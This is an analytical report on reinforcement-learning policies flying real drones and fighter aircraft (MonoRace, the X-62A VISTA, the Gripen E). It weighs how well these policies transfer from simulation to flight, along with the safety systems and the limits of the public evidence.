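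The Delft team trained this policy in a simulator without images. The simulator calculates the forces from the motor speeds, then the drone's next position and rotation, in steps of a hundredth of a second. Co-author Guido de Croon explained in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* that the policy does not need images because a separate system estimates the drone's state. The policy gets perfect state information in training and the Kalman filter's estimate in flight.

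The reward again centred on progress towards the next gate:

progress reward = *λ* × min(reduction in distance, *v*ₘₐₓ × length of the step)

The number *λ* sets how much progress counts, and *v*ₘₐₓ caps the speed that earns extra reward. A lower cap gives a slower, safer policy. Other terms penalised crashes, high rotation rates and passing far from a gate's centre. An early policy switched its motors almost entirely between minimum and maximum power, which overheated them. The simulator had no equations for heat, so training did not discourage this behaviour until the team added a penalty for abrupt changes.

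To cross the sim-to-real gap, the team estimated the drone's physical parameters from fast real flights, then varied most of them by 40% or 50% in training, with somewhat narrower ranges for the fastest policy. It needed no residual models. Domain randomisation failed in Swift's tests, but the two teams used different drones, ranges and estimation systems, and Delft had already fitted its simulator to flight data. Delft's result suggests that domain randomisation can be enough for drone racing, though perhaps only if it starts from a reasonably accurate model.

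The idea for MonoRace's control network came from spaceflight. ESA researchers developed networks of this kind to guide spacecraft, then tested them on Delft's drones (ESA, 2025). The networks first learned by imitating mathematically optimal flights. They worked perfectly in simulation but crashed real drones, no matter how much the team improved the model. Reinforcement learning made them robust enough to race. That training method also worked in games, but much of the rest comes from control engineering.

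### What the simulator could not predict

During the competition, the Delft team trained several policies and named each after its best time in seconds, from the fast M16 to the cautious M23. The team ran each policy 100 times in simulation, with physical parameters varied by up to 30%. The average simulated times were close to the real flight times, and every policy completed about 90% of its simulated runs.

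The simulator was much worse at predicting crashes. It did not model the vision system's errors, which caused some of the real crashes. The policies M23 and M17 had almost the same success rate in simulation, but M23 completed 88% of 43 real flights and M17 completed five of seven. These samples are small.

M17 crashed twice, both times because hard turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit. Its readings were then sometimes wildly wrong, and the Kalman filter lost track of the drone. The team solved this by comparing the measured acceleration with the physics model's prediction, and using the prediction whenever the two differed too much. M17 then completed all three of its remaining flights.

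The camera's long cables also bent in hard turns and picked up interference, which corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images on ten recorded flights. The drone once completed the course with half of its images corrupted. On the flight with 75% corrupted, it flew more than 25 metres without a valid image, passed one gate and crashed into the next.

Crashes also shifted the camera in its flexible mount. An angle error of two degrees puts the estimated position of a gate ten metres away off by 35 centimetres, a large error for an opening 1.5 metres wide. After a crash, the team flew a lap with one of its safer policies, then adjusted the camera angles in software until the predicted gate outlines matched the recorded images. This recovered the angles to within about one degree.

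These failures have no counterpart in chess or Go. A better racing policy would not have prevented them, because the policy can only act on the position it receives.

### The Abu Dhabi race of April 2025

The race that MonoRace won took place on 11 and 12 April 2025, although Popular Science dates the victory to November. Bahnam and colleagues give the April dates, and records from the time support them. CTU (2025), the Prague university behind a rival team, published its report on 14 April, TU Delft (2025) recorded the win on 15 April, and ESA described it in July. Popular Science may have confused the race with the next season, for which TU Wien Informatics says its team trained in October and November 2025. The MonoRace paper appeared in *Science Robotics* only in October 2026, so a forecaster who used its publication date would place the milestone a year and a half too late.

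The track had 11 gates, and each run was two laps. MonoRace's best time was 16.56 seconds by the drone's own estimate, or 16.59 by the organisers' clock. Its top speed was 28.23 metres a second, about 102 kilometres an hour. Delta's *AI Drone from TU Delft outpaces human pilots at World Championship* had reported 95.8 kilometres an hour just after the race. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) reports that another team, which reached the podium in several events, had a top speed of 43.2 kilometres an hour in the main time trial. Both teams had the same hardware, so the difference came mainly from software.

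The MonoRace drone had no map of the surrounding hall, but its software had the locations of the gates, and the team trained its policies for this particular course. Live Science was therefore wrong to write that the drone flew without a preloaded map of the course. MonoRace still achieved more than Swift in this respect, because the team had to adapt to a track that it had not chosen and could not measure precisely. MonoRace's vision system relies on rectangular gates, whereas a human pilot can fly through gates of an unfamiliar shape without special preparation.

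MonoRace won the time trial against 13 other autonomous drones and then beat three human champions in a knockout tournament. It finished in 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final, and neither opponent has a recorded time. The official results list no time for either side in the final, but a member of the Delft team told ESA that its drone crossed the finish line first. Human times in the other heats ranged from 19.71 to 24.07 seconds, which is good evidence that MonoRace was faster, even without a time from the final.

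In most heats between an autonomous drone and a person, only the winner recorded a time. Two other autonomous drones lost their quarter-finals to people this way, and a third lost its semi-final. The race for third place was the only heat with times for both sides. An autonomous drone won it in 19.14 seconds, and the human finished in 19.71.

A team therefore has to trade speed against reliability. M23 was the most reliable policy, but at about 23 seconds it would have lost to a person who flew a clean run in 20. M17 was fast enough to beat anyone who finished, but it succeeded in only five of seven flights. If that was its true success rate, it would complete three heats in a row only about 36% of the time. The Delft team took even more risk by retuning its network between heats and using the fastest version, M16, from the semi-final on. The team won, but one tournament isn't enough to estimate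 how often it would win again.

### The 2026 final: speed, reliability and recovery

The next championship took place in Abu Dhabi in January 2026. The fastest autonomous lap took 12.032 seconds, but the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) by five heats to four in the best-of-nine final between human and machine. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026), which TII itself published, describes how Kim often let the drone take an early lead, flew clean lines behind it and benefited when it crashed. In the deciding heat, the drone clipped a gate and could not continue.

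A margin of one heat is weak evidence that the winner is better, because a drone with a 60% chance of winning each heat would still lose a best-of-nine final 27% of the time. The two finals also involved different machines and people, so the second does not invalidate the first. Together, they suggest that the best autonomous drones can outpace human champions but do not reliably beat them.

Lap times measure speed, and reliability is the share of runs that a drone completes. The ability to recover and carry on after something goes wrong can make up for mistakes. For example, if a person and a drone each hit something in 30% of heats, and the person can continue after half of these collisions but the drone after none, the person fails to finish 15% of heats and the drone 30%. TII's Aaesha Al Shehhi said recovery was the difference in the final, where Kim fell and recovered but her team's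 drone could not.

The training used for Swift and MonoRace helps to explain this weakness. Both simulators end a practice flight as soon as the drone hits a gate. This helps the policy learn to avoid gates, but it gets no practice at recovering from a collision, when a person would level the drone and look for the course again. Engineers could add recovery to the training, but they would need to simulate impacts and damaged propellers, which is much harder than simulating clean flight. The drone would also still have to work out where it was.

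Other drones in the air make both problems worse. When four autonomous drones raced together in January 2026, two clipped gates almost immediately, another went off course and only one completed the track. The 2025 championship had already included a race of this kind, although Dajani writes that the 2026 race was believed to be the first. The Delft drone, which finished third in the 2025 race, flew much faster than the others, caught up with another team's drone and crashed into it because it had no way of detecting other aircraft.

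Al Shehhi said that air disturbances from a nearby drone can upset the sensors and that unfamiliar lighting can affect the camera. Kim also complained of turbulence from the drone in front of him, but he could see that drone. Neither Swift nor MonoRace learned by self-play, and neither was rewarded in training for beating an opponent. In effect, they learned to fly fast time trials and then raced against people. This approach would not work in a dogfight, because winning one requires following the other aircraft.

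### Intercepting another aircraft

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* adds an opponent, which only tries to escape. The interceptor is a 2.9-kilogram aeroplane built from off-the-shelf parts and intended as a step towards cheap defences against long-range attack drones. In training, coming within three metres of the target counted as an interception. The interceptor also flew against a real aircraft, and in all three successful attempts the pilots took over before the two could collide.

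A program finds the target in the image from a camera in the nose and draws a box around it. The range then follows from the width of the box:

range = focal length × wingspan / width of the box

A target with a 1.7-metre wingspan appears about 19 pixels wide at 100 metres when the camera's focal length is 1,108 pixels. If the box around the target is four pixels too narrow, the estimated distance rises to about 127 metres. A Kalman filter smooths these estimates and continues them when the program loses the target. The policy uses the filter's output to set the throttle and control surfaces 50 times a second, with no conventional autopilot in between.

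Training began with a slow target nearby. Whenever the policy intercepted 75% of targets, training moved on to harder targets, more wind and longer gaps in detection, but it stalled before the end of this curriculum. The team trained more than 120 policies and reported the results of the one that succeeded in real flight, so the results are weak evidence of how a typical policy would perform.

The first flight tests went badly, and the team could not tell whether the policy was flying poorly or flying well towards the wrong place. One fault was the slow telemetry, which arrived at no more than half the rate used in training. (A mismatch in the other direction may do less harm. MonoRace's policy ran at 500 commands a second although its simulator advanced only 100 times a second.) Another fault was an input that counted the time since the start of the chase. This number stayed small in simulation,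 but in real flight the controller ran continuously while a pilot switched its control of the aircraft on and off. The number therefore grew far beyond its range in training, and the team removed the input.

To test control separately from perception, the team replaced the real target with a virtual one. A script calculated where a target at given coordinates would appear in the interceptor's camera image and sent the corresponding bounding box to the Kalman filter. The aircraft was real, but missed or false detections could no longer affect the test.

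| Target | Source of the box | Attempts | Interceptions counted by the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary, virtual | Calculated | 6 | 5 |
| Moving at 8 metres a second, virtual | Calculated | 8 | 4 |
| Real aircraft, with evasive manoeuvres | Camera and detection program | 6 | 3 |

The five successes against a stationary target show that the policy could fly the real aircraft to a chosen point. Against the moving target, its best pass came within 30 centimetres. Two attempts were near misses, which might have been control errors. In the other two failures the aircraft steered away, probably because the Kalman filter had estimated an unreasonable position for the target. Using a virtual target therefore removed detection errors but still left estimation errors.

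The first attempt against the real aircraft failed at perception. The detection program locked on to a bird or another aircraft, which the operators also mistook for the target, and the policy chased it normally. Better flying would not have helped. Training had included missed detections but no false ones.

In the three successful attempts against a real aircraft, the target's flight log failed, so the team estimated the distances from video as 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres. The last two estimates come from still images taken before the interceptor passed beneath the target, when it probably came closer. Even so, the test does not establish that it met the three-metre standard each time. A person also had to aim the interceptor and confirm the detection before each attempt.

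In simulation, the policy usually did better than two classical guidance methods, but not against the fastest targets. When targets flew at 20 metres a second, a method that keeps the nose pointed at the target succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 70% for the policy, which had trained mostly on slower targets. The team did not test the classical methods in real flight, so it is unknown whether the policy's usual advantage would hold there. The interceptor also could not catch some attack drones from behind, because its top speed is about 144 kilometres an hour and theirs exceeds 250.

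After the flights, the team discovered a mistake in its simulator's equations that made turning about twice as hard as it should have been. The policy had flown successfully anyway. The team was lucky that the mistake made turning harder. If it had made turning too easy, the policy might have learned to depend on turns that the real aircraft could not make. The mistake resembles the exaggerated delay that had helped the X8, the small flying wing, fly steadily.

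### Balloons and a small-scale dogfight

A balloon is a much slower aircraft. Loon, a project of Google's parent company Alphabet, used balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access. The balloons had no engines for steering, so they moved up or down to find a wind blowing in a useful direction. *Autonomous Navigation of Stratospheric Balloons Using Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller trained in simulation to keep a balloon within 50 kilometres of a chosen place. The simulator added random changes to historical wind data so that the controller would learn to cope with forecast errors.

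In a 39-day controlled experiment over the Pacific, the learned controller outperformed Loon's existing one. Its training algorithm descended from one that had learned to play Atari video games, so the method transferred. The conditions were also favourable, because the controller had minutes between decisions, a poor decision seldom ruined a flight, and there was no opponent to adapt to its weaknesses. People do not compete at balloon station-keeping, so a forecaster who counted only victories over people would have missed this useful physical application.

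A reported dogfight between small aircraft in China involved a human opponent, but the evidence for it is much weaker. In 2023 the South China Morning Post reported that an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a program had beaten one flown remotely by a person on the ground. Drone racers normally fly by remote control, but it puts fighter pilots at a disadvantage because they can't feel the aircraft move or look around freely, and any delay in the link slows their reactions. The researchers disclosed little about the test, so outsiders can't tell how much these handicaps mattered or how the program got its opponent's position.

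If the report is accurate, real aircraft repeated the kind of result seen in the AlphaDogfight Trials within three years, though at a small scale. That would be useful as one entry in a record of lags between simulation and flight, but it is a poor basis for estimating how a program would do against a pilot in a fighter.

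## Flight tests on fighter aircraft

Since December 2022, engineers have let learned policies fly full-size fighters, with software that limits what each policy can do and a pilot on board who can take over. They can't let an untested policy make its mistakes in the air, because a fighter that flies into the ground or another aircraft can kill people, whereas a drone that clips a gate only loses the heat and needs repairs.

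### How a policy gets control of an F-16

Most of the American tests have used the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that belongs to the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Its computers can make it handle like a different aircraft. According to the U.S. Air Force's *X62A Vista*, almost a thousand students and staff have used it, including to practise testing aircraft with dangerously poor handling. An upgrade in 2022 gave it the computing power to run learned policies.

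An F-16 is very hard to fly without a computer. Its designers made it less stable to improve its manoeuvrability, so it does not return to steady flight by itself after a disturbance. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, Search (2025) explains that the pilot in effect sends requests to the flight control system, which works out how to move the control surfaces. Search, an Air Force test pilot, thinks a policy that moved the surfaces directly would probably fail. The policies in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which the AlphaDogfight Trials had prepared for, therefore used the stick, rudder and throttle, as a pilot does. The policies for the small X8 flying wing and the MonoRace drone controlled the surfaces or motors directly.

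*Outgoing director of research at TPS shapes legacy via X-62A VISTA* (Hatch, 2023) describes a new computer that hosts the policies. A Lockheed Martin program called the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS) sends the policy the aircraft's state and translates the policy's commands for the rest of the aircraft. Separate software from Calspan makes the X-62A behave like whichever aircraft the engineers choose. According to Calspan's *X-62A completes first successful VSS flight*, this software runs alongside the original flight control computer.

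ASDNews' *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air* (2023) names one more component, Lockheed Martin's Model Following Algorithm. A computer calculates how the aircraft being imitated would respond to a command, and a controller moves the real aircraft's control surfaces to reproduce that motion. Engineers usually narrow the sim-to-real gap by making the simulator more realistic, but model following also narrows it by making the aircraft behave more like the simulation.

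The X-62A's controller can't completely close the gap between the simulated and real aircraft, because it has to measure an error before correcting it and is limited by what the engine and wings can provide. The controller may still have made the X-62A unusually easy to fly for a policy trained in simulation. A policy that flies the X-62A well might do less well on a standard F-16.

### Safety trips and safety pilots

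The X-62A's main protection is a system much older than the policies. The Air Current reported that it was first proven in the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits on how the aircraft flies. When the aircraft approaches one of these limits, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. Engineers call this a safety trip. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that just after a trip things still seem to be going badly, and then slowly improve. He rated all these test flights as no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

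Dogfights had further rules. According to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a fight had to stop if the policy went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. The policies also had to stay inside the airspace set aside for the test, and the safety pilot could disconnect them at any time. Shield AI, which developed one of the policies, had bought Heron Systems, the winner of the AlphaDogfight Trials, in 2021.

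Staying inside an airspace boundary requires looking ahead, because an aircraft can't stop. In a level turn at speed *V* and bank angle *φ*, the turning radius is

*V*² / (*g* tan *φ*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 metres a second and a bank of 60 degrees, that is about 2.4 kilometres. An aircraft flying straight at the boundary has to start such a turn at least that far away.

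Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested software for this purpose on the X-62A in September 2024. The software repeatedly simulates an escape manoeuvre, a level turn of up to 180 degrees, starting from the aircraft's present state. Let *m* be the smallest margin to any limit during the simulated escape. The software then sends the aircraft a mixture of two commands:

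command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × escape command

*λ* = *e*^(−*βm*)

The number *β* sets how late the software intervenes. When the aircraft is far from any limit, *m* is large, *λ* is close to zero, and the pilot flies as usual. As *m* approaches zero, *λ* approaches 1 and the escape command takes over. By that point the aircraft is following a manoeuvre that stays within the limits, so *m* can't become negative as long as the aircraft moves as the simulation predicts.

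A human pilot then deliberately tried to break the limits in 14 test points (planned trials within a flight) over five flights. The software kept the aircraft above its altitude floor, below its ceiling and inside the boundary. In one test the pilot repeatedly tried to bank towards the boundary while the software held the aircraft parallel to it at 75 degrees of bank. A level turn at that angle takes 3.9 g, just under the team's 4 g limit.

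The limit on g was the one the aircraft broke. Singletary and colleagues had modelled the load on the aircraft, *N*, as following the commanded load, *u*, with a simple lag:

rate of change of *N* = (*u* − *N*) / *τ*

where *τ* sets how slowly the load responds. In this model *N* always moves towards *u* and never passes it, so capping the command at 4 g should have capped the load at 4 g. The real load went over by a fraction of a g, because the real response is more complicated. If it behaved like a well-damped spring (with a damping ratio of 0.7), a jump from 1 g to 4 g would overshoot by about 0.14 g.

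The team considered the violations minor and suggested adding a margin or using a better model. The aircraft also bobbed when the pilot pushed against the altitude floor, as control passed back and forth between pilot and software. These are the most precise published measurements of how the X-62A's behavior differs from a simplified model. A human pilot flew these tests, but a learned policy's commands would go through the same aircraft.

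### The first flights, December 2022

The table lists the tests that developers and their sponsors have announced, with what they disclosed about each.

| Date | Aircraft and task | Opponent | Source of target data | Flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | X-62A, dogfights and BVR fights | Simulated | Simulation | 12 |
| September 2023 | X-62A, dogfights | Crewed F-16 | Data link | Some of 21 since December 2022 |
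| May–June 2025 | Gripen E, BVR fights | A crewed Gripen D in one flight | Onboard sensors | 3 |
| Announced February 2026 | X-62A, missile evasion | Not disclosed, presumably simulated missiles | Not disclosed | Not disclosed (over 100 test points) |
| April 2026 | X-62A, interceptions | T-38 jet trainer | Infrared sensor | 8 |
| Announced July 2026 | Standard F-16, flight under a policy's control | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
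| Announced November 2026 | Gripen E, BVR fights | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reported 12 flights of the X-62A between 1 and 16 December 2022. AFRL's own policies fought one-on-one beyond visual range, and policies from DARPA's programme flew dogfights. All the opponents were simulated, so there was no second aircraft to hit, and the policies could have exact information about their opponents. The flights mainly tested whether a policy trained in simulation could control a real aircraft.

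DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) names four developers of the dogfighting policies: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which had organised the AlphaDogfight Trials. Ryan Hefron, who ran the programme, said the team had no major problems but found "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA did not publish the size of these differences. ASDNews reported that policies flew the aircraft for more than 17 hours in total.

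The X-62A let DARPA skip its planned tests on small aircraft, and Hefron said this saved a year or more. Having a suitable test aircraft therefore affected when this milestone was reached, independently of how good the policies were.

### The dogfights of 2023

In September 2023 the policies flew against a real F-16 with a pilot on board. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to offensive ones, including nose-to-nose attacks. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their combined speed of approach, they were just over a second from meeting.

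Heron's program had won in simulation partly by shooting head-on at close range. The real fights kept the aircraft out of the range where this tactic scored most. At 2,000 feet, the Trials' scoring rule gave only 40% of the maximum damage rate. Even a policy that flew as well as it had in simulation would therefore have needed another way to win.

Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disconnects the policy during the dogfights. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* adds, citing a DARPA video, that the policies broke none of the training rules that human pilots follow. This is a good result, but so few flights can't establish that takeovers are rare. The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and only some of them included a crewed opponent. Even if all 21 had, seeing no takeovers would be consistent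 with a true rate of up to about 13% per flight. The officials also didn't give a number for automatic safety trips.

In those 21 flights, the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software and reprogrammed the policies almost daily. The first figure is hard to interpret because retraining a neural network changes its numerical weights, which may change its behaviour completely without changing a line of code, while a change to data recording may take hundreds of lines. But the frequent reprogramming does show that the team tested a series of revised programs rather than a single fixed one. The flights are evidence that the method transferred with repeated corrections. It is unknown whether Heron's 2020 program could have flown the aircraft without changes.

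In May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, rode in the X-62A while a policy flew it in a dogfight against another crewed F-16. The flight showed strong confidence in the safety arrangements but added little public information about how well the policies fight.

### Who won?

Officials told reporters that the policies had generally performed well, but declined to give a win-loss record, citing national security. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* quotes Hefron's reply that asking who won "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance" of the tests. Gray made a similar point in DARPA's video, describing dogfighting as a problem the team chose so it could start testing autonomous systems in the air, and saying the lessons would apply to other tasks.

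The reply is a reasonable description of the programme's purpose. Dogfight training is dangerous even for two human pilots, and a team that wants to learn whether a policy can fly safely near another aircraft doesn't need a fair contest. It might choose starting positions that favour one side, stop fights early or repeat the same manoeuvre, so a tally of wins from these flights could be misleading.

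But the reply doesn't show how skilled the AI is. The secrecy isn't evidence either way, because the Air Force would have reasons to withhold a strong record as well as a weak one. Forecasters therefore have no public win rate from real flight to compare with the simulated 5–0 result.

Shield AI's co-founder Brandon Tseng told The War Zone that the company's fighter pilot program wins 99.9% of engagements. He did not specify the opponents or the setting, but the figure almost certainly comes from simulation rather than flight tests, because measuring a loss rate of one in a thousand takes at least about a thousand fights, and 21 flights would have had to include nearly 50 fights each.

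The other figure is a standard for deciding when a policy was ready to fly. Shield AI required a policy to kill its opponent in more than 90% of fights it started on the offensive, and to die in fewer than 10% of those it started on the defensive. These percentages are not results from the air. An offensive start also gives the policy an advantage, whereas Heron's 5–0 came from neutral starting positions.

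### From flight data back to the simulator

Shield AI says it trained its policies around the clock in simulation, in millions of dogfights a day. The best policies faced increasingly capable opponents in a league, much as AlphaStar had when training for StarCraft II. Before flying, a policy that did well enough ran on real aircraft hardware connected to a simulator, a test that can reveal delays and faulty connections without risking an aircraft.

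After each flight, engineers and pilots discussed what the policy had done, and the engineers changed its training before the next flight. In early flights, for example, pilots found the policy closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested tying its closing speed to its distance from the target. Shield AI added this constraint to the training and reported immediate improvements in precision and safety.

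The company did not publish its rule, but a simple version shows why such a rule helps. Suppose the closing speed may be at most *k* times the distance *d*. A policy that always closes as fast as it is allowed then follows

*d*(*t*) = *d*(0) · *e*^(−*kt*)

With *k* = 0.1 per second, the aircraft takes 11 seconds to close from 3,000 feet to 1,000, slowing continuously, and never reaches zero distance. If it held its initial closing speed of 300 feet a second, it would collide after ten seconds.

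This correction used experienced pilots' judgement to change what the policy learned to do, without making the simulator's physics more accurate. Swift's makers made the other kind of correction, using flight data to adjust the simulator itself. Shield AI says only that simulation and flight "do not match one-to-one", so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement in its policies came from better physics and how much from pilots' advice.

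Repairs can be quick. AFRL reported that its team updated policies with flight data and flew them again within hours, and Hatch puts the time at as little as 14 hours. This speed depends on the safety trips. The engineers did not have to prove each new policy safe, because the older system would disconnect it if it approached a limit.

The wider programme moved more slowly than this cycle. According to Search, preparing for flight involved dozens of organisations and months of planning, the programme cost tens of millions of dollars, and training took some teams years. But a team from the Air Force and MIT that joined in 2022 trained and flew a policy within six months. The policy was based on a liquid time-constant network, a neural network in which the speed of the artificial neurons' responses depends on their inputs.

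### Missile evasion

In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced Have Remy, a project in which a policy flew the X-62A in a missile-evasion scenario. The Aviationist reported that students at the Test Pilot School defined the scenario, helped shape the training and flew with the policy in more than 100 test points. Lockheed Martin said its simulation software, Supermassive, ran the policies through billions of missions in hours. The policy then flew in a more accurate F-16 simulator before flying the aircraft.

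Lockheed Martin described the result as "robust sim-to-real transfer". It did not publish how often the policy escaped, in simulation or in flight, so there is no way to calculate how much performance the policy lost in the transfer. It also did not publish the number of flights, and The Aviationist could not tell whether the team had gone through the cycle of training and flight once or many times.

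The most interesting part of the project may be a set of monitoring algorithms that measure how closely a policy's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. This measurement is needed to judge transfer. Even a summary of the data from Lockheed Martin would be better evidence than another announcement of a successful flight.

Lockheed Martin also said that its engineers reproduced the policy's real-world behaviour in simulation, corrected the policy and tested the update within hours. This is closer to repair by correcting the simulator than Shield AI's example is.

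### Finding the target with an infrared sensor

Until 2026, the X-62A's policies did not have to find their opponents. In the 2023 dogfights, the crewed F-16 sent its position and motion to the X-62A. Search estimates that this information may amount to fewer than 100 numbers, whereas a fighter's real sensors can produce megabits of data a second that must be processed into a usable description of the opponent.

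In April 2026, a project called HAVE HEAT tested a policy with a real sensor on the X-62A. The sensor, a Legion Pod, searches for aircraft by their heat and tracks them. It passed its tracking data to the policy, which flew the X-62A into a position suitable for an attack. Lockheed Martin (2026) reported 27 interceptions in eight flights against a real T-38 jet trainer. The company said that integrating the policies with the aircraft and testing them on the ground took three months.

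An infrared sensor of this kind measures the direction of a target directly, but not its distance. One way to get the distance is to fly across the line of sight and measure how much the direction changes. If the fighter moves a distance *b* and the direction changes by a small angle *θ*, the distance to a stationary target is about

*r* = *b* / *θ*

An error *δ* in the angle causes an error of about *r*²*δ*/*b* in the distance. With *b* = 2 kilometres and an angular error of a thousandth of a radian, the distance is off by 200 metres at 20 kilometres and by 800 metres at 40. A moving target makes the calculation harder. Lockheed Martin did not say how the policy or the pod dealt with distance, or whether another source supplied it.

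The announcement also omits the number of attempts, so the success rate behind the 27 interceptions is unknown. It is also unclear whether the T-38 tried to escape, and a conventional guidance program can steer towards a target that flies predictably. An interception ended with a good position, not a simulated kill. HAVE HEAT did demonstrate that a policy can fly a fighter on data from a real sensor, with whatever noise and gaps that sensor produced on those flights.

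Search lists several sensor problems that combat would add: radar can give ambiguous distances and speeds, warning receivers can report threats that don't exist, and infrared cameras can lose a target that contrasts too little with the sky. Without satellite positioning, an aircraft's estimate of its own position may also drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more, about 25 metres a minute. A dogfighting policy that compares this estimate with an opponent's position sent by data link would soon aim at the wrong place.

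*AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) describes a second project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, that ran alongside HAVE HEAT. Its engineers installed another developer's policy and tested safety rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operators. Ryan also reports that the X-62A is due to receive a radar, which would let policies use a second kind of sensor.

### Standard F-16s

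The X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind, and its model-following software may make it easier for policies to control. The US Air Force and DARPA therefore began converting a few ordinary F-16s under the VENOM programme. DARPA (2026) announced in July that a policy was flying one of these aircraft in tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida.

Each aircraft gets a kit that connects the policy to its flight controls and sensors, and a pilot can switch between human and AI control. According to DARPA, the engineers did this without changing the F-16's core software. This makes conversion more practical, since changing that software could mean retesting the whole aircraft. It also shows that a learned policy can control an aircraft that wasn't built to imitate others.

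DARPA did not disclose an opponent, the number of flights or any measure of performance. It plans to use the aircraft for BVR fights involving several aircraft. James Valpiani, who managed the programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform and how far people can trust it in modern warfare.

### BVR trials on the Gripen E

By then, Sweden's Gripen E had also flown under the control of a policy. The German company Helsing developed the program, called Centaur, and the Gripen's manufacturer, Saab, installed it. According to Helsing (2025), Centaur was trained by self-play reinforcement learning, gathering decades of simulated combat experience in as little as 24 hours. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot when to fire. A safety pilot could take back control at any time.

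Saab (2025) counted three flights of the Gripen E, the first on 28 May 2025. DefenseMirror's *Saab Tests AI Co-Pilot in Gripen Fighter Jet for First Time* (2025) dates the third to 3 June. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* reported that only the third had a human-piloted opponent, a Gripen D, and that the other two were "conducted via a simulator". Because Saab counts all three as flights, this probably means that the opponent was simulated in those two.

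Press accounts muddled other details. Gandhi's *AI takes over Gripen E fighter jet in dogfight trial* called the test a dogfight, although it took place beyond visual range. Shephard Media wrote that a pilot carried out Centaur's commands, but both companies said Centaur had control of the aircraft.

Saab says the Gripen E tracked its target with sensor data, ten months before the X-62A did so in HAVE HEAT. The team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and switched off the information a fighter normally receives from command and control to see whether Centaur could cope without it. This is a harder test of sensing than a fight with a data link to the opponent. But neither Saab nor Helsing published who won, and Helsing gave no data to support its claim that Centaur already had "human-level capabilities".

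Saab then built its own policies. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*, published in November 2026, reports that these policies had flown the Gripen E in beyond-visual-range scenarios after millions of simulated flight hours. Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* adds that Saab designed its training system to take on new tasks and aircraft without being rebuilt. Neither article gives the number of flights, identifies an opponent or reports a result.

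According to Dagens PS's *Därför satsar Saab på AI i Gripen*, Saab's Peter Nilsson has also said that an hour-long simulated exercise can generate data worth a billion hours of a human pilot's flying. This is hard to reconcile with a total of millions of hours, unless the two figures count different things. Either way, KataGo's weakness shows that the amount of practice is a poor measure of skill.

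### Control, tactics, sensing and certification

Almost everything known about these flights comes from the organisations that built the policies, paid for them or flew them. These organisations have reasons to announce successes and withhold failures, and in military work they may have to keep both secret. Their statements are still good evidence for some claims, such as that several governments and companies have independently let learned policies fly crewed fighters and that the aircraft have returned.

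Control of the aircraft is the best-supported achievement. Policies trained in simulation have flown standard F-16s, the Gripen E and the X-62A, which they flew through hard manoeuvres near another aircraft. Conventional flight computers provided much of this control by keeping the aircraft stable and converting the policies' commands into movements of the control surfaces. This fits the BVR Sim experiment, in which policies transferred between simulated aircraft when each aircraft had a well-tuned inner-loop controller.

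Helsing trained Centaur by self-play, and Shield AI used a league of opponents. This training is also closer to the method used for games than the training of the table tennis robot or the racing drones, none of which used self-play. Self-play and league training, which were designed for contests, can therefore produce policies that fly a real fighter, but it is unclear how much they contribute to winning in the air.

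The evidence is thinnest on tactical skill. No public account compares a frozen policy's results in the air with its results in the simulator, or with those of a conventional rule-based program in the same fights. There is also no public flight evidence on how a policy performs against opponents who can study it over months, as human players studied KataGo's weaknesses.

Tests used simulated targets in 2022, then real sensor data on the Gripen E in 2025 and the X-62A in 2026. The disclosed tests have involved one target at a time, and the X-62A's target was a training aircraft. No developer has reported a flight test against jamming or decoys, which an enemy would use.

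Certification of learned policies has hardly begun. Valpiani said in 2024 that there was no civil or military route to certify one for systems on which safe flight depends. Testing alone would take far too long to prove a policy safe. If a policy flies for *n* hours without a dangerous failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. The 17 hours flown in December 2022 would put that limit at roughly one failure in six hours. To show a rate below one in 100,000 hours, a policy would need to fly for 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, and retraining it would arguably restart the count.

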